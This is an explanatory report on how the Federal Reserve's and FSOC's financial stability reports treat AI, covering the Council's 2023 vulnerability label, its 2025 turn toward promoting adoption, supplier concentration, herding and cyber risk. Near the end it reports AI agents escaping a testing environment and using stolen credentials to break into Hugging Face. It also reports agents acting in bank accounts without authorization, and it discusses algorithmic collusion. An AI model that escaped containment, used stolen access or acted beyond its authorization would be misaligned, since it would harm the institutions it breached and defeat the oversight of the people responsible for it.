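# Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Stability Reports of the Federal Reserve and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

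## The two reports and the Fed Chair's seat on the Council

Two official publications assess threats to the US financial system as a whole. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, issues the *Financial Stability Report* twice a year. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (the Council, or FSOC), a body of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, issues an annual report. Both now discuss artificial intelligence (AI). The Council first named it a vulnerability of the financial system in December 2023, and 87% of the market contacts in the Fed's autumn 2026 survey cited it as a risk, up from 50% that spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026).

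The Chair of the Federal Reserve heads the Board that issues the Financial Stability Report and is one of ten people who vote on the Council's annual report. But the two reports have different authors and legal standing, so a statement about AI carries different weight depending on which report it appears in.

### The Council

Congress created the Council in the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis of 2007–09. Some observers blamed the crisis partly on how the United States divides financial regulation among many agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), they argued that gaps and silos between the agencies kept regulators from responding effectively as threats built up. The Council brings the regulators together and asks them to look beyond their usual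 remits.

Section 111 of the act, which stands in federal law as the U.S. Code's *Financial Stability Oversight Council established*, sets up a council of ten voting and five nonvoting members. Nine of the voters head federal bodies:

- the Treasury (its Secretary is the Council's Chairperson)
- the Federal Reserve Board
- the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks
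- the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau
- the Securities and Exchange Commission
- the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation
- the Commodity Futures Trading Commission
- the Federal Housing Finance Agency
- the National Credit Union Administration

The tenth voting member is an independent member with insurance expertise, whom the President appoints for six years with the Senate's consent. Five nonvoting members advise the Council. Two are from the Treasury, the directors of the Federal Insurance Office and the Office of Financial Research, which collects data for the Council. The other three are state officials, one each for insurance, banking and securities. The Council must meet at least once a quarter and makes most decisions by simple majority.

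Section 112, titled *Council authority* in the U.S. Code, gives the Council three purposes. The first is to identify risks to US financial stability, whether they arise from the distress or ordinary activities of large, interconnected financial companies or from outside the financial marketplace. The second is to promote market discipline by ending any belief among shareholders and creditors that the government will cover their losses if such a company fails. The third is to respond to emerging threats. Including risks from outside finance matters for AI because many of the companies that sell models and computing power to banks are not financial companies.

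The Council's most forceful tool is designation, which places a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, or seven votes when every seat is filled, and the Treasury Secretary, as Chairperson, must be among them. The Treasury Secretary can therefore block a designation alone, but the Fed Chair cannot, even though the Fed would have to supervise the company. For most other problems, the Council has to rely on persuasion. It can recommend that the responsible regulator apply new or stricter standards to a risky activity, and it can point out gaps in regulation.

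Section 112 also fixes what the annual report must contain:

- the Council's own activities
- significant market and regulatory developments, with an assessment of what they mean for stability
- potential emerging threats
- all designations, with the reasons for them
- any recommendations for settling disputes between member agencies over jurisdiction, and what came of them
- recommendations to improve the integrity, efficiency, competitiveness and stability of US financial markets, to promote market discipline and to maintain investor confidence

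The section leaves much to judgment. It does not define an emerging threat, and it does not use the word "vulnerability", the category in which the Council places AI and its other concerns. The last item on the list is also broad, so the statute supports the Council as much in encouraging a technology for the sake of efficiency as in warning about it.

### What the Fed Chair does on the Council

The Fed Chair has one of the Council's ten votes. The Treasury Secretary runs the meetings and testifies on the annual report before the House and Senate committees that oversee finance. Section 112 does not give the Fed Chair a veto over the report or a separate chapter in it.

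When the Council submits its report, each voting member must also send Congress a signed statement. It must say either that the member thinks the Council, the wider government and private firms are doing all they reasonably can to keep the financial system stable, or what more the member thinks they should do.

The voting members approved the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) on December 14, 2023, and all ten chose the second form, using a single text with Jerome Powell, then the Fed Chair, among the names above it. The text called for additional actions, the first being that the issues and recommendations in the annual report "should be fully addressed". AI was one of those issues, so Powell formally told Congress that the Council's recommendations on AI deserved action. But the same sentence covered commercial real estate, digital assets and every other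 subject in a long report, so it is weak evidence of what Powell personally thought about AI.

Fed staff probably shape the annual report at least as much as the Chair's vote does. According to the minutes of the Council's meeting on December 6, 2024 (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2025), Fed staff helped to present all three subjects of the closed session. A supervisor from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed large banks' loans to hedge funds, and economists from the Board in Washington spoke on life insurers and nonbank mortgage companies. In the open session, a Treasury official and Stefan Jacewitz of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City introduced the 2024 annual report, and Jacewitz gave an overview of its 14 vulnerabilities.

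The Council needs this help because it has few people of its own. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, told the same meeting that the Council's secretariat had fewer than ten staff when she took over. The act allows federal agencies to lend the Council employees without charge.

The minutes are less helpful on the members' own views. They summarize the Chairperson's remarks and the staff presentations at length, then note that "Council members" asked questions and held a discussion, without attributing views to anyone by name. Powell attended, but the minutes do not record what he said.

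The Council seat belongs to whoever chairs the Fed. Powell's term as Chair ended on May 15, 2026, and Powell stayed on as chair pro tempore until a successor took over, Quartz (2026) reported. Kevin Warsh was sworn in on May 22, 2026, for a term that runs to May 21, 2030, according to the Federal Reserve's *Kevin Warsh takes oath of office as chairman* (2026). Warsh has held the Council vote since being sworn in. Powell remains a Fed governor, a position that carries no vote on the Council. The 2026 annual report is the first that can come before Warsh.

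### The Financial Stability Report

The Board of Governors issues the Fed's report on its own authority, with no other agency involved. No outside regulator votes on the text, and no one signs a statement to Congress. The series goes back to November 2018, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* page. The Board says it publishes the report to promote public understanding, transparency and accountability for its views.

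In its May 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Federal Reserve Board calls a financial system stable when lenders and markets can supply households, communities and businesses with the financing they need, even when adverse events, or shocks, hit. A vulnerability is a feature of the system that would make the damage from a shock worse. The Board concentrates on vulnerabilities because shocks are hard to predict, while vulnerabilities build up and recede slowly enough to monitor.

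The bank failures of March 2023 show the difference between a vulnerability and a shock. Silicon Valley Bank's vulnerability was that it had for some time relied heavily on deposits above the federal insurance limit, held by a concentrated group of customers. The shock was the rise in interest rates, which cut the market value of many bank assets. Depositors who stood to lose money had a strong reason to withdraw before others did, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council found that they withdrew more than 20% of the bank's deposits in one day. A bank with mostly insured depositors could have taken the same loss on its assets with far less danger of a run.

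The Board sorts vulnerabilities into four categories and gives a short assessment of each. The assessments below come from the Federal Reserve's *Overview* (2026), also from May.

- Asset valuations. When prices are high relative to economic fundamentals or to their own history, they have further to fall. The Board judged these pressures "elevated", with share prices in the upper part of their historical range relative to earnings.
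- Borrowing by businesses and households. Heavy debts force borrowers to cut spending when their incomes drop, and their lenders take losses. The verdict was "moderate". Total debt relative to the size of the economy had fallen to levels last seen in the early 2000s, though some riskier companies were struggling to service their loans.
- Leverage in the financial sector, meaning the extent to which financial firms invest with borrowed money. A highly leveraged firm has little of its own capital to absorb losses, so it may have to stop lending or sell assets. The Board called this vulnerability "notable": hedge fund leverage was near its record, while banks held close to the most capital they have ever had.
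- Funding risks. Many institutions promise investors their money back at short notice but put it into assets that are hard to sell quickly. If investors all ask at once, the institution has to sell at fire-sale prices, which pushes down the value of what everyone else holds. The verdict was "moderate".

The framework has no category for AI, so the Board can discuss it only under one of these four, for instance as a high share price or a company's debt, or in the separate chapter on near-term risks. The Board acknowledges that the framework does not capture risks that are novel or hard to quantify, a limit directly relevant to a new technology. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, shows that the edition of November 13, 2026 kept the same structure.

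In the near-term risks chapter, the Board picks a few plausible shocks and traces how each might spread, given the vulnerabilities it has just described. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* covered three: cyberattacks and other cyber events, a long conflict in the Middle East, and a further rise in long-term interest rates. The Board attached no probabilities to these shocks, and including them does not mean that it expects them to happen.

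### The survey of salient risks

The percentages that newspapers report come from a box in that same chapter. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the Fed's regional banks, ask market contacts, including professionals at broker-dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms, which shocks would most harm the functioning of the US financial system if they occurred in the next 12 to 18 months. The staff questioned 23 contacts in September and October 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* chapter of that autumn, and 20 in March and April 2026.

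Each percentage in the survey is the share of contacts who named a given shock, and a contact can name several. The five most common answers in spring 2026 drew 75%, 70%, 50%, 50% and 45% of the group. These add up to 290%, so the average contact named nearly three of the five. In a group of 20, each person accounts for five percentage points, so a shift of five or ten points between two surveys could easily come from one or two people, or from a change in who answered.

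The answers also reflect recent news. Federal Reserve figures show that no contact cited an oil shock in autumn 2025, but 70% did by the following spring, after the outbreak of the conflict with Iran. That response is sensible, but it means a large jump can reflect recent events as much as any slow change in the financial system.

The count also does not rank shocks by severity. In spring 2026, a successful cyberattack was not among the most-cited risks, yet respondents still considered it the one with the most severe potential consequences. The question covers the harm a shock would cause if it occurred, but not its likelihood. The Federal Reserve adds that the answers do not represent the views of the Board or the New York Fed. A headline that "the Fed" ranks AI as the top threat therefore misattributes the ranking, which comes from a couple of dozen people in the markets.

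### Recommending and assessing

Only the Council's annual report recommends action, and the Council can rarely enforce what it recommends. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC)* notes that the Council generally lacks direct regulatory authority. In May 2024, for example, the Council approved a special report on nonbank mortgage companies and asked Congress for legislation because existing powers were too weak to deal with the risks. At the December meeting, a Treasury official told the members that Congress had not acted.

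The *Financial Stability Report* only assesses vulnerabilities, but the Federal Reserve Board, which publishes it, also has powers of its own. The Board supervises banks and runs stress tests on the large ones. It also uses its assessment of vulnerabilities when setting the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that it can require large banks to hold when the risk of above-normal losses is high.

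## How the Council named AI a vulnerability in 2023 and what it did next

In its annual report of December 14, 2023, the Council called the use of AI in financial services an "emerging vulnerability". Two years later, after nearly all its members had changed, it dropped that description and set up a group whose tasks include finding regulations that hold back the adoption of AI. Neither step changed a rule by itself, but both showed regulators, Congress and banks how the Council wanted them to approach AI.

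### The 2023 label

Banks were using AI long before 2023. The Financial Stability Oversight Council noted in the report that this use had grown over time, and that some forms of regression analysis, a decades-old statistical technique, could arguably count as AI. Generative AI tools, which produce text, code and images, became broadly available early in 2023, and the Council thought they might speed up adoption.

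Section 3.3.3 of the report covers AI in about two pages. Financial firms were using AI to detect fraud, serve customers, review documents and assess applications for consumer credit, some extensively and others much less. The Council accepted that AI could cut costs and improve accuracy. Its main worry was "explainability". With many AI models, a bank can see a model's output but not how the model produced it. That makes it hard to judge whether the model suits its purpose, and errors or bias may go unnoticed.

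The data behind the models were a related concern. In a traditional statistical model, a person usually decides in advance which variables to include. With AI, the form of the model depends more on the data, which may come from a loose collection of documents instead of a formal dataset. A model can also be overfit, following its training data so closely that it performs badly in new conditions. Generative AI can also produce false statements in convincing prose and give different answers to the same question, and a bank may not know or control the data behind it.

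Overfitting is probably the most relevant of these problems to financial stability, since a crisis brings conditions that are missing from data collected in calm years, but the Council did not develop that point. Most of the section deals with failures inside a single firm, and some of the harms, such as biased lending, could be serious for customers without endangering the financial system. Six weeks earlier, the Council had approved an Analytic Framework that describes the channels through which risks commonly spread, but the AI section contains little analysis of that kind. The Council based the label more on the pace of adoption and the opacity of the models than on a detailed explanation of how AI could cause or worsen a crisis.

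The Council's recommendations were mild, with no new rule and no limit on any use of AI. It recommended monitoring developments in AI so that oversight would keep up with or stay ahead of the risks while allowing for efficiency and innovation. It asked firms and regulators to build up their expertise. It noted that existing requirements on risk management and fair lending may already apply to AI, and it supported work on cybersecurity by the G7 group of large economies.

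### What the label can do

Naming a vulnerability has no direct legal effect, so no bank has to change its conduct and no agency has to write a rule. Each member acts under the laws that its own agency administers. For example, the Fed and two other bank regulators did not need the Council's permission when they issued joint guidance in June 2023 on how banks should manage their relationships with outside suppliers. The guidance covers companies that sell AI models to banks, and it came out six months before the Council named AI a vulnerability.

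Under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the Council can formally recommend that a regulator apply new or stricter standards. The regulator must then adopt those standards or similar ones, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. The Council did not use this procedure for its 2023 recommendations on AI, so no agency was required to respond.

The label's remaining effect was to draw attention to AI. It put the subject before Congress and gave agency heads a reason to assign staff to it. Even so, AI started as a low priority. In 2023 the Council had a committee of deputies and six other staff-level committees. One of the six worked on climate-related financial risk, but none was specifically for AI.

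### Could the Council designate an AI supplier?

Designation is the only Council power that could bind a company directly. The Council may designate a nonbank financial company if the company's distress, or the size, concentration or interconnectedness of its business, could threaten US financial stability. This standard seems at first to fit a dominant supplier of AI models or cloud computing, because a supplier that thousands of banks relied on would be both concentrated and interconnected.

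The obstacle is the phrase "nonbank financial company". Section 102 of the act restricts it to companies predominantly engaged in financial activities, meaning those activities make up at least 85% of consolidated revenues or assets. A technology company that earns its money from software, advertising or retail falls far below that threshold, as does an AI developer that sells to every industry, even if many of its customers are banks.

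A vendor that does almost nothing but process financial data for others might be an exception, because federal rules treat that work as a financial activity. It would still have to be important enough to threaten the whole financial system. The act also lets the Council reach the financial activities of a company that has organized itself to evade the law, but that does not cover a supplier that never had a financial business.

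Under a separate part of the act, the Council can designate financial market utilities as systemically important. These utilities operate the systems through which financial institutions transfer, clear or settle payments and trades. A cloud company may host the software of such a system without operating the system. The Council therefore probably could not designate any of the large general-purpose AI or cloud suppliers under the plain terms of the statute.

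Regulators can still oversee suppliers through their customers, and some can examine the suppliers' services directly. In 2023 the Council said that the agencies overseeing credit unions and housing finance lacked adequate powers to do so, and it asked Congress to grant them. For cloud computing, the Council relied on cooperation through a steering group of regulators, financial firms and cloud companies. The Treasury had set up the group, which had eight workstreams and reported to the Council.

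The request to Congress was narrower in the summary of FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), covering only the housing finance regulator. The Council acknowledged there that financial regulators have "varying degrees of authority" over outside suppliers.

### The 2024 conference and report

In June 2024 the Council and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a conference on AI and financial stability. Treasury Secretary Yellen spoke about the opacity of AI models, weak risk management, and the links that form when many firms rely on the same data and models. The last concern was more about risk to the whole financial system than most of what the Council wrote about AI in 2023.

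That December, FSOC's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) kept AI among 14 areas of vulnerability, under the same heading and section number as the year before. The Council described the risks to US financial stability as similar to the previous year's "at a high level", though some had changed in important ways. Its definition of financial stability, taken from the Analytic Framework, was close to the Fed's and was based on resilience to shocks.

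### The 2025 report

A year later the Council had a new chairperson, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and a different idea of financial stability. In the 2025 report's opening letter, Bessent pointed out that the Dodd-Frank Act does not define the term. He argued that monitoring vulnerabilities is important but not sufficient, because financial stability also depends on long-term economic growth and on economic security, meaning secure domestic production and reliable access to resources.

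Under the new definition, which counts growth as part of stability, a technology that raises productivity makes the financial system more stable, and a regulation that delays the technology can make the system less stable. The Council could therefore start treating AI as a remedy instead of a vulnerability without any new finding about its risks.

The Council also replaced the report's 14 vulnerabilities with four "key areas of focus": the market for US government debt, cyber risk, the regulation of banks and credit unions, and AI. Only these four come with specific policy recommendations. Ten other subjects, including commercial real estate and investment funds, moved to a section on developments to monitor. Climate-related financial risk, which had its own section in 2023 and 2024, no longer has one.

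The new AI section, "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability", is mostly about benefits. The Council cited estimates that generative AI raises individual workers' productivity by 12% to 56%. It described how lenders could use cash-flow records to assess people with little credit history, and how AI had helped one member agency prevent or recover more than $4 billion in improper payments. These are reasons to expect AI to be useful, but they are weaker evidence that it makes the financial system resilient, since gains for individual workers do not automatically carry over to the economy, and growing economies have financial crises too. The Council also noted that chief executives expect significant effects only in three to ten years.

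The Council devotes only one paragraph to the risks of widespread adoption, covering misuse by malicious actors, threats to national security, cyber risk and "other unanticipated risks". The section no longer discusses the explainability problem, which was central in 2023, or the tendency of generative AI to make things up. The Council mentions dependence on outside AI suppliers only as a difficulty for smaller firms.

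The vulnerability the Council named in 2023 was the use of AI in financial services. In 2025 the Council also told financial institutions to watch their exposure to AI companies, whose valuations assume strong future earnings, and asked its members to monitor the effects of AI on jobs and household finances. A fall in the value of AI companies could hurt even a bank that uses no AI, a risk the 2023 section did not cover.

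The main recommendation was that member agencies use a new AI Working Group. The Council gave it four tasks:

- to explore how AI could make the financial system more resilient
- to monitor risks to stability from the adoption of AI, inside and outside finance
- to find valuable uses of AI that regulators could adopt in their own work
- to bring officials and companies together to identify "regulatory impediments" to responsible adoption by financial firms

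The last task reverses the emphasis of 2023, when the Council asked whether oversight was keeping up with AI. The working group is to ask whether oversight is an obstacle to its use. The two questions are compatible, since a rule can be both outdated and too weak, but a group that spends its meetings on one may have little time for the other.

The members approved the report unanimously on December 11, 2025, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2025). Powell is the only person who signed all three member statements, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. He therefore endorsed the Council's recommendations on AI in the same words when the Council treated AI as a vulnerability and later when it treated AI as something to harness.

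### Bessent's reasons

Bessent defended the new approach before the Senate Banking Committee on February 5, 2026. In *Statement from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, he told the senators that the old reports had described nearly every major market and financial sector as a vulnerability, and that the new structure removed the "white noise". The criticism is fair, because a list of 14 vulnerabilities gives a reader little help in deciding which matter most, and a regulator with limited staff cannot pursue all of them equally.

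The Council's shift from caution to promotion on AI depends on Bessent's argument that excessive regulation causes stagnation, which itself threatens stability. He wanted the Council to encourage private firms to reduce risks before it recommended more regulation, and to help pare back rules that stifle lending and innovation. His argument about noise does not explain the shift, because the Council kept AI as one of only four priorities and so evidently did not consider it noise.

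Bessent cited the bank failures of 2023 as evidence. He said supervisors had been preoccupied with climate, reputation and governance, and had missed the real dangers. The Council's 2023 report attributed the failures to poor risk management and heavy reliance on uninsured deposits. Both explanations could be true, because distracted supervisors are more likely to overlook a badly run bank. But Bessent's statement contains no evidence that the distraction caused the failures, and the failures are little help in judging whether AI needs more supervision or less.

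When answering questions, Bessent was more cautious about AI. FedScoop's *Treasury pushing for ‘robust’ use of AI in banking* (2026) reports the Secretary as saying that there was still "a great amount of learning to do" and that regulators were working with firms to introduce AI gradually, with robust use as the eventual aim. Bessent also said that AI could be a risk in the hands of state and non-state actors. Asked about a sandbox, in which firms could test AI tools for a limited time while regulators evaluated the risks, Bessent called it a "very interesting option" that the Treasury was considering.

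### The case that the Council is playing down the risk

Critics of lighter regulation think the danger is that many firms depend on the same technology. In an August 2026 response to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that a few dominant AI models could lead financial firms to act alike and so amplify shocks. It also argued that existing laws on safety and soundness, securities and consumer protection already allow much of what is needed, "if regulators want to use them".

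The Council had made a similar point about existing rules in 2023, so the disagreement is largely about how regulators should use the powers they already have. If Better Markets is right about herding, a bank cannot solve the problem by managing its own models well, because the danger comes from what all the other banks are using. Someone has to look at the whole system, which is the Council's job. The 2025 AI section's failure to discuss herding is the strongest support for the critics, though it does not show that herding is likely.

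On September 24, 2026, attorneys general from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa called on Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. They warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system", along with critical infrastructure and national security, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026).

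The attorneys general cited a series of incidents at AI companies. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their agents had reached the open web and acted unlawfully. The attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents, and a guarantee that federal law would not override state laws.

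The Illinois Attorney General did not mention the Council in announcing the letter, and none of these incidents involved a bank. The letter is weak evidence about how financial firms use AI, but it is more relevant to where a shock might come from. An agent that can break into a software library with stolen credentials might do the same to a bank or its suppliers, and the Council's responsibilities include risks from outside finance.

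The attorneys general were also asking for the opposite of what federal banking agencies had been doing. The agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals with some autonomy, from their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

### What the working group has produced

The Council's most visible work on AI since the 2025 report has been the *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, a set of meetings with industry that it runs with the Treasury's AI Transformation Office. The meetings bring together financial institutions, technology firms, regulators and specialists to find the most valuable uses of AI and practical ways to expand them "while preserving safety and soundness". The opening roundtable, on March 4, 2026, dealt with strategy and governance. The series also covers the use of AI to generate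 value, cybersecurity and risk management, and the implications of AI for financial stability.

At the Council's meeting on July 15, 2026, Treasury staff briefed members on the AI Working Group and the four roundtables held by then, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The quarterly review of financial stability at the same meeting included a discussion of AI's implications for labor and capital markets, so the Council was still looking at risks. But the readout mentions no findings or recommendations from the working group and identifies no regulatory impediments.

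The members also heard about public comments on proposed new guidance for designating nonbank companies. The guidance could change how readily the Council designates companies, but it could not extend designation to companies outside the statute.

AI was less prominent at the next meeting, on September 29. Treasury staff covered technological innovation in their quarterly review, and the Council heard presentations on household finances and the reform of bank supervision, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), a Treasury readout republished by Newsroom America. The readout lists no separate agenda item on the AI Working Group. The members judged the financial system resilient.

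Treasury staff presented plans for the 2026 annual report in July, but the Council had not published it by early December. It approved each of the previous three reports in the first half of December.

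## Risks from financial firms' use of AI: shared suppliers, similar models and cyberattacks

A faulty AI model at one bank mainly harms that bank and its customers. A problem threatens the whole financial system only if it hits many firms at once or spreads from one firm to others. AI could cause such a problem if many firms depend on the same supplier, if their models lead them to make the same trades, or if attackers break into systems that many of them share.

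### Supplier concentration

The Federal Reserve noted in its November 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that building and running a generative AI model can cost so much that firms rent one from an outside company. The rented model may run in a cloud company's data centers. A bank can therefore depend on two outside companies for a single tool, and its competitors may depend on the same two.

If one of these suppliers has an outage, every tool built on its services can stop at the same time. Suppose many banks use the same model to screen payments for fraud, and it stops working. Each bank then has to either hold payments until its staff can check them or let them through unchecked. If most banks hold them, companies that are waiting for money may miss payments of their own.

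The Federal Reserve said in May 2026 that an event preventing a financial institution from providing its services could make markets harder to trade in, weaken the confidence of investors and depositors, and force sales of assets. The effects are likely to be larger when customers cannot easily switch to another supplier.

A supplier can also do harm while its service is running. A bad update to a credit-scoring model could make many lenders misjudge the same borrowers, and they might take longer to notice this than an outage because the model would still produce scores.

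US officials have stated this risk cautiously. In 2023 the Financial Stability Oversight Council called reliance on cloud companies and other outside suppliers a "potential risk to financial stability", but did so outside its section on AI. The Fed also used conditional wording in May 2026, writing that attacks on critical suppliers "could affect multiple institutions". The European Central Bank (ECB) is firmer. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić treats heavy reliance on "a small cluster of third-party providers" as already adding to operational risk.

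The available figures show that financial firms use the cloud widely, but not how much they rely on the same suppliers. The Council cited a 2023 industry survey in which 98% of financial organizations used some form of cloud computing, up seven percentage points from 2020, and 59% stored or processed regulated banking information there. A bank that keeps only its email in the cloud would count toward the 98%. Neither figure shows what share of firms would stop working if a particular supplier failed, and neither covers AI models.

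A real outage is better evidence, although it involved ordinary software rather than AI. On January 30, 2023, a ransomware attack hit ION, an Irish company whose software processes derivatives trades. According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, 16 of the roughly 60 registered US futures brokers used the affected product. They had to manually match and settle trades and calculate the collateral that customers owed. ION did not restore most of its services until February 19.

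No one defaulted. The brokers had disaster plans, and the clearinghouses, which stand between buyers and sellers, did not use the ION product and could help. So more than a quarter of the firms in a market can lose a key supplier for almost three weeks without a crisis, at least when the firms at the center of the market do not depend on it too. The case is less reassuring for AI, because a bank that has used AI for years to review documents or screen payments may no longer have enough staff who know how to do the work manually.

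The outage also kept some brokers from sending timely and accurate trade data to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which had to delay a weekly report that traders follow closely.

Even in normal times, regulators have trouble seeing which firms depend on which suppliers. A few months after the ION attack, criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and compromised more than 1,000 organizations around the world. Some victims were exposed only because one of their vendors used the program. A bank can depend on an AI company indirectly in the same way, when it buys software that relies on another company's model.

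The Treasury's 2023 study of cloud services found that financial firms did not get enough information from cloud companies to monitor them properly. One of the groups the Treasury set up afterward was still trying to define what the industry meant by "cloud concentration risk", which made the risk hard for regulators to measure.

ECB researchers found that firms can share a risk by relying on the same technology, even if they use it for different purposes, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, one bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection could fail together if both run on the same model. A list of how each firm uses AI would not reveal this risk, because the two uses would look unrelated.

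However, a shared supplier may give a firm better technology and more skilled staff than it could afford alone. Many cloud failures also affect only one customer. The Council cited a 2019 estimate that up to 95% of cloud breaches came from human errors such as faulty settings, and an error in one customer's settings usually does not affect the supplier's other customers. Concentration may therefore make small failures rarer but large ones worse, and too few large failures have occurred to show whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

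### Correlated models

Similar models can cause trouble even when every supplier's service works as designed. Suppose many investment funds build their trading tools on the same base model or train them on the same data. When bad news arrives, the tools all signal to sell. The funds sell together, the price drops further than the news justifies, and the drop may set off more selling.

When the Council approved its 2023 report, Gary Gensler, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that it accurately described small-scale problems such as bias and lack of explainability, but wanted regulators to look at herding too. Gensler said it was reasonable to expect that everyone would end up building on one base model, because the United States already had in effect one search engine and three large cloud companies. Firms could then herd, perhaps without knowing it, because "they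 get the same signal from the base model or data aggregator", according to American Banker's *FSOC raises alarm on financial stability risks from AI*.

This was one member's forecast, and the Council's section on AI that year does not mention herding. The forecast of a single base model has not come true so far, since several companies compete to build the most advanced models. But Gensler's argument does not depend on a monopoly, because competing models can still respond alike if their developers trained them on much the same data.

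A simple example with invented numbers shows why similarity matters. Ten firms trade the same asset. Each firm's daily order flow, meaning its purchases minus its sales, averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1 billion. Let r be the correlation between any two firms' order flows: 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they always move together. For n firms, the standard deviation of the total, in billions of dollars, is

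√(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

The formula comes from adding up variances. Each of the n firms contributes 1, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of firms contributes r.

- At r = 0, the total's standard deviation is about $3.2 billion, because some firms' purchases largely offset other firms' sales.
- At r = 0.2, it is about $5.3 billion.
- At r = 0.8, it is about $9.1 billion, close to the $10 billion that ten identical firms would produce.

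The swings in total order flow nearly triple from the first case to the last, but no single firm trades more erratically, so a supervisor who examined the ten firms one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The example leaves out how far prices would move, which depends on how many other investors are willing to take the opposite side. It also does not show that AI raises r. Traders read the same news long before they used AI, so r was never zero, and it is unclear whether AI raises or lowers it.

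The Federal Reserve addressed that question in a two-page box on AI and algorithmic trading in its November 2025 report. Traditional trading algorithms apply fixed rules in billionths of a second. Newer AI models can learn from experience and analyze text, but they are slower, so they suit some kinds of trading better than others. Most uses of AI in trading seemed to extend established techniques, and firms reportedly saw them as making trading more efficient without fundamentally changing how it works.

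The Fed accepted the long-standing concern that correlated trading by algorithms that react to events in the same way could cause rapid price swings and flash crashes. But it also said AI could reduce this risk, because models that use more information and more complex logic may produce more varied signals than simple rules do, making it less likely that everyone sells at once. The Fed cited a 2025 working paper by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee on this point.

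The evidence on suppliers is also mixed. High development costs could lead traders to use the same few models, while cheaper access to advanced tools could bring in smaller firms with different strategies.

The Fed also considered collusion. Researchers have found that self-learning algorithms could collude without anyone instructing them to, leaving markets less liquid and prices less informative. The economist Laura Veldkamp replied that a trader can make large profits by refusing to collude when others do, so algorithms are more likely to end up different from one another. Her point about incentives also applies to herding, because a trader who buys and sells when everyone else does gets poor prices.

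The Fed said it could not dismiss the risk, but that correlated trading by algorithms had not necessarily harmed markets in the past. It added that circuit breakers, which halt trading after sharp price moves, can help if related markets use them at the same time.

There are reasons to give this reassurance limited weight. The historical evidence comes largely from older and simpler algorithms. The Fed also relied partly on conversations with market participants, who know their own systems best but cannot see their rivals', and herding depends on how similar those systems are. Firms have a strong incentive to differ from one another in trading but a weaker one in lending, where a bank loses little by turning down the same applicants as its competitors. If many lenders' models rated the same kind of borrower as riskier in a recession, that whole group could lose access to credit, and lending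 has no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor, was more worried a year later. In a speech in Milan on November 16, 2026, he said that traders who used a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more widely. But he also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Herding by such models is therefore mostly a future risk. A governor's speech carries less authority than a report from the whole Board.

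Barr extended the argument from trading to bank deposits. An AI agent that manages a customer's money might detect signs of strain at a bank, or a better interest rate elsewhere, and move the deposit at once. If many agents did this together, it would amount to a bank run, and banks and regulators would have less time to respond.

Bank runs have already become much faster without AI agents. Washington Mutual lost 10% of its deposits in its 2008 run, and Wachovia lost 4%. According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, those runs lasted between 7 and 15 business days, compared with one day at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Deposit insurance limits the danger, but even an AI agent acting for a fully insured customer might move the money to get a better rate.

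Limited but direct evidence shows that AI agents are already trying to use bank accounts. Barr said that major banks had found agents attempting to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorization. These attempts show a problem of identity and control, but they are still far from a bank run.

### Cyberattacks

AI affects cyber risk in three ways, and a warning about one of them does not always apply to the others.

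- Attackers can use AI to find and exploit flaws in software. This threatens a bank even if it uses no AI itself.
- Attackers can target a bank's own AI systems, for example by feeding a model misleading data or by taking control of an agent that has access to accounts. This risk grows as banks adopt AI.
- Banks and their suppliers can use AI in defense, to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them.

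A cyberattack can threaten the whole financial system in much the same way as a supplier's failure, but an attacker can choose the target and timing that would do the most damage. If AI makes attacks cheaper, more attackers can attempt them.

In the AI section of its 2023 report, the Financial Stability Oversight Council mentioned cyber risk only briefly, as one example of the risks to a firm's safety and soundness. Elsewhere in the report, it supported a group of regulators studying whether firms' use of AI might create new weaknesses in critical financial systems. It also noted that few cyberattacks by pro-Russian groups had succeeded against the US financial system and that any disruption had been negligible.

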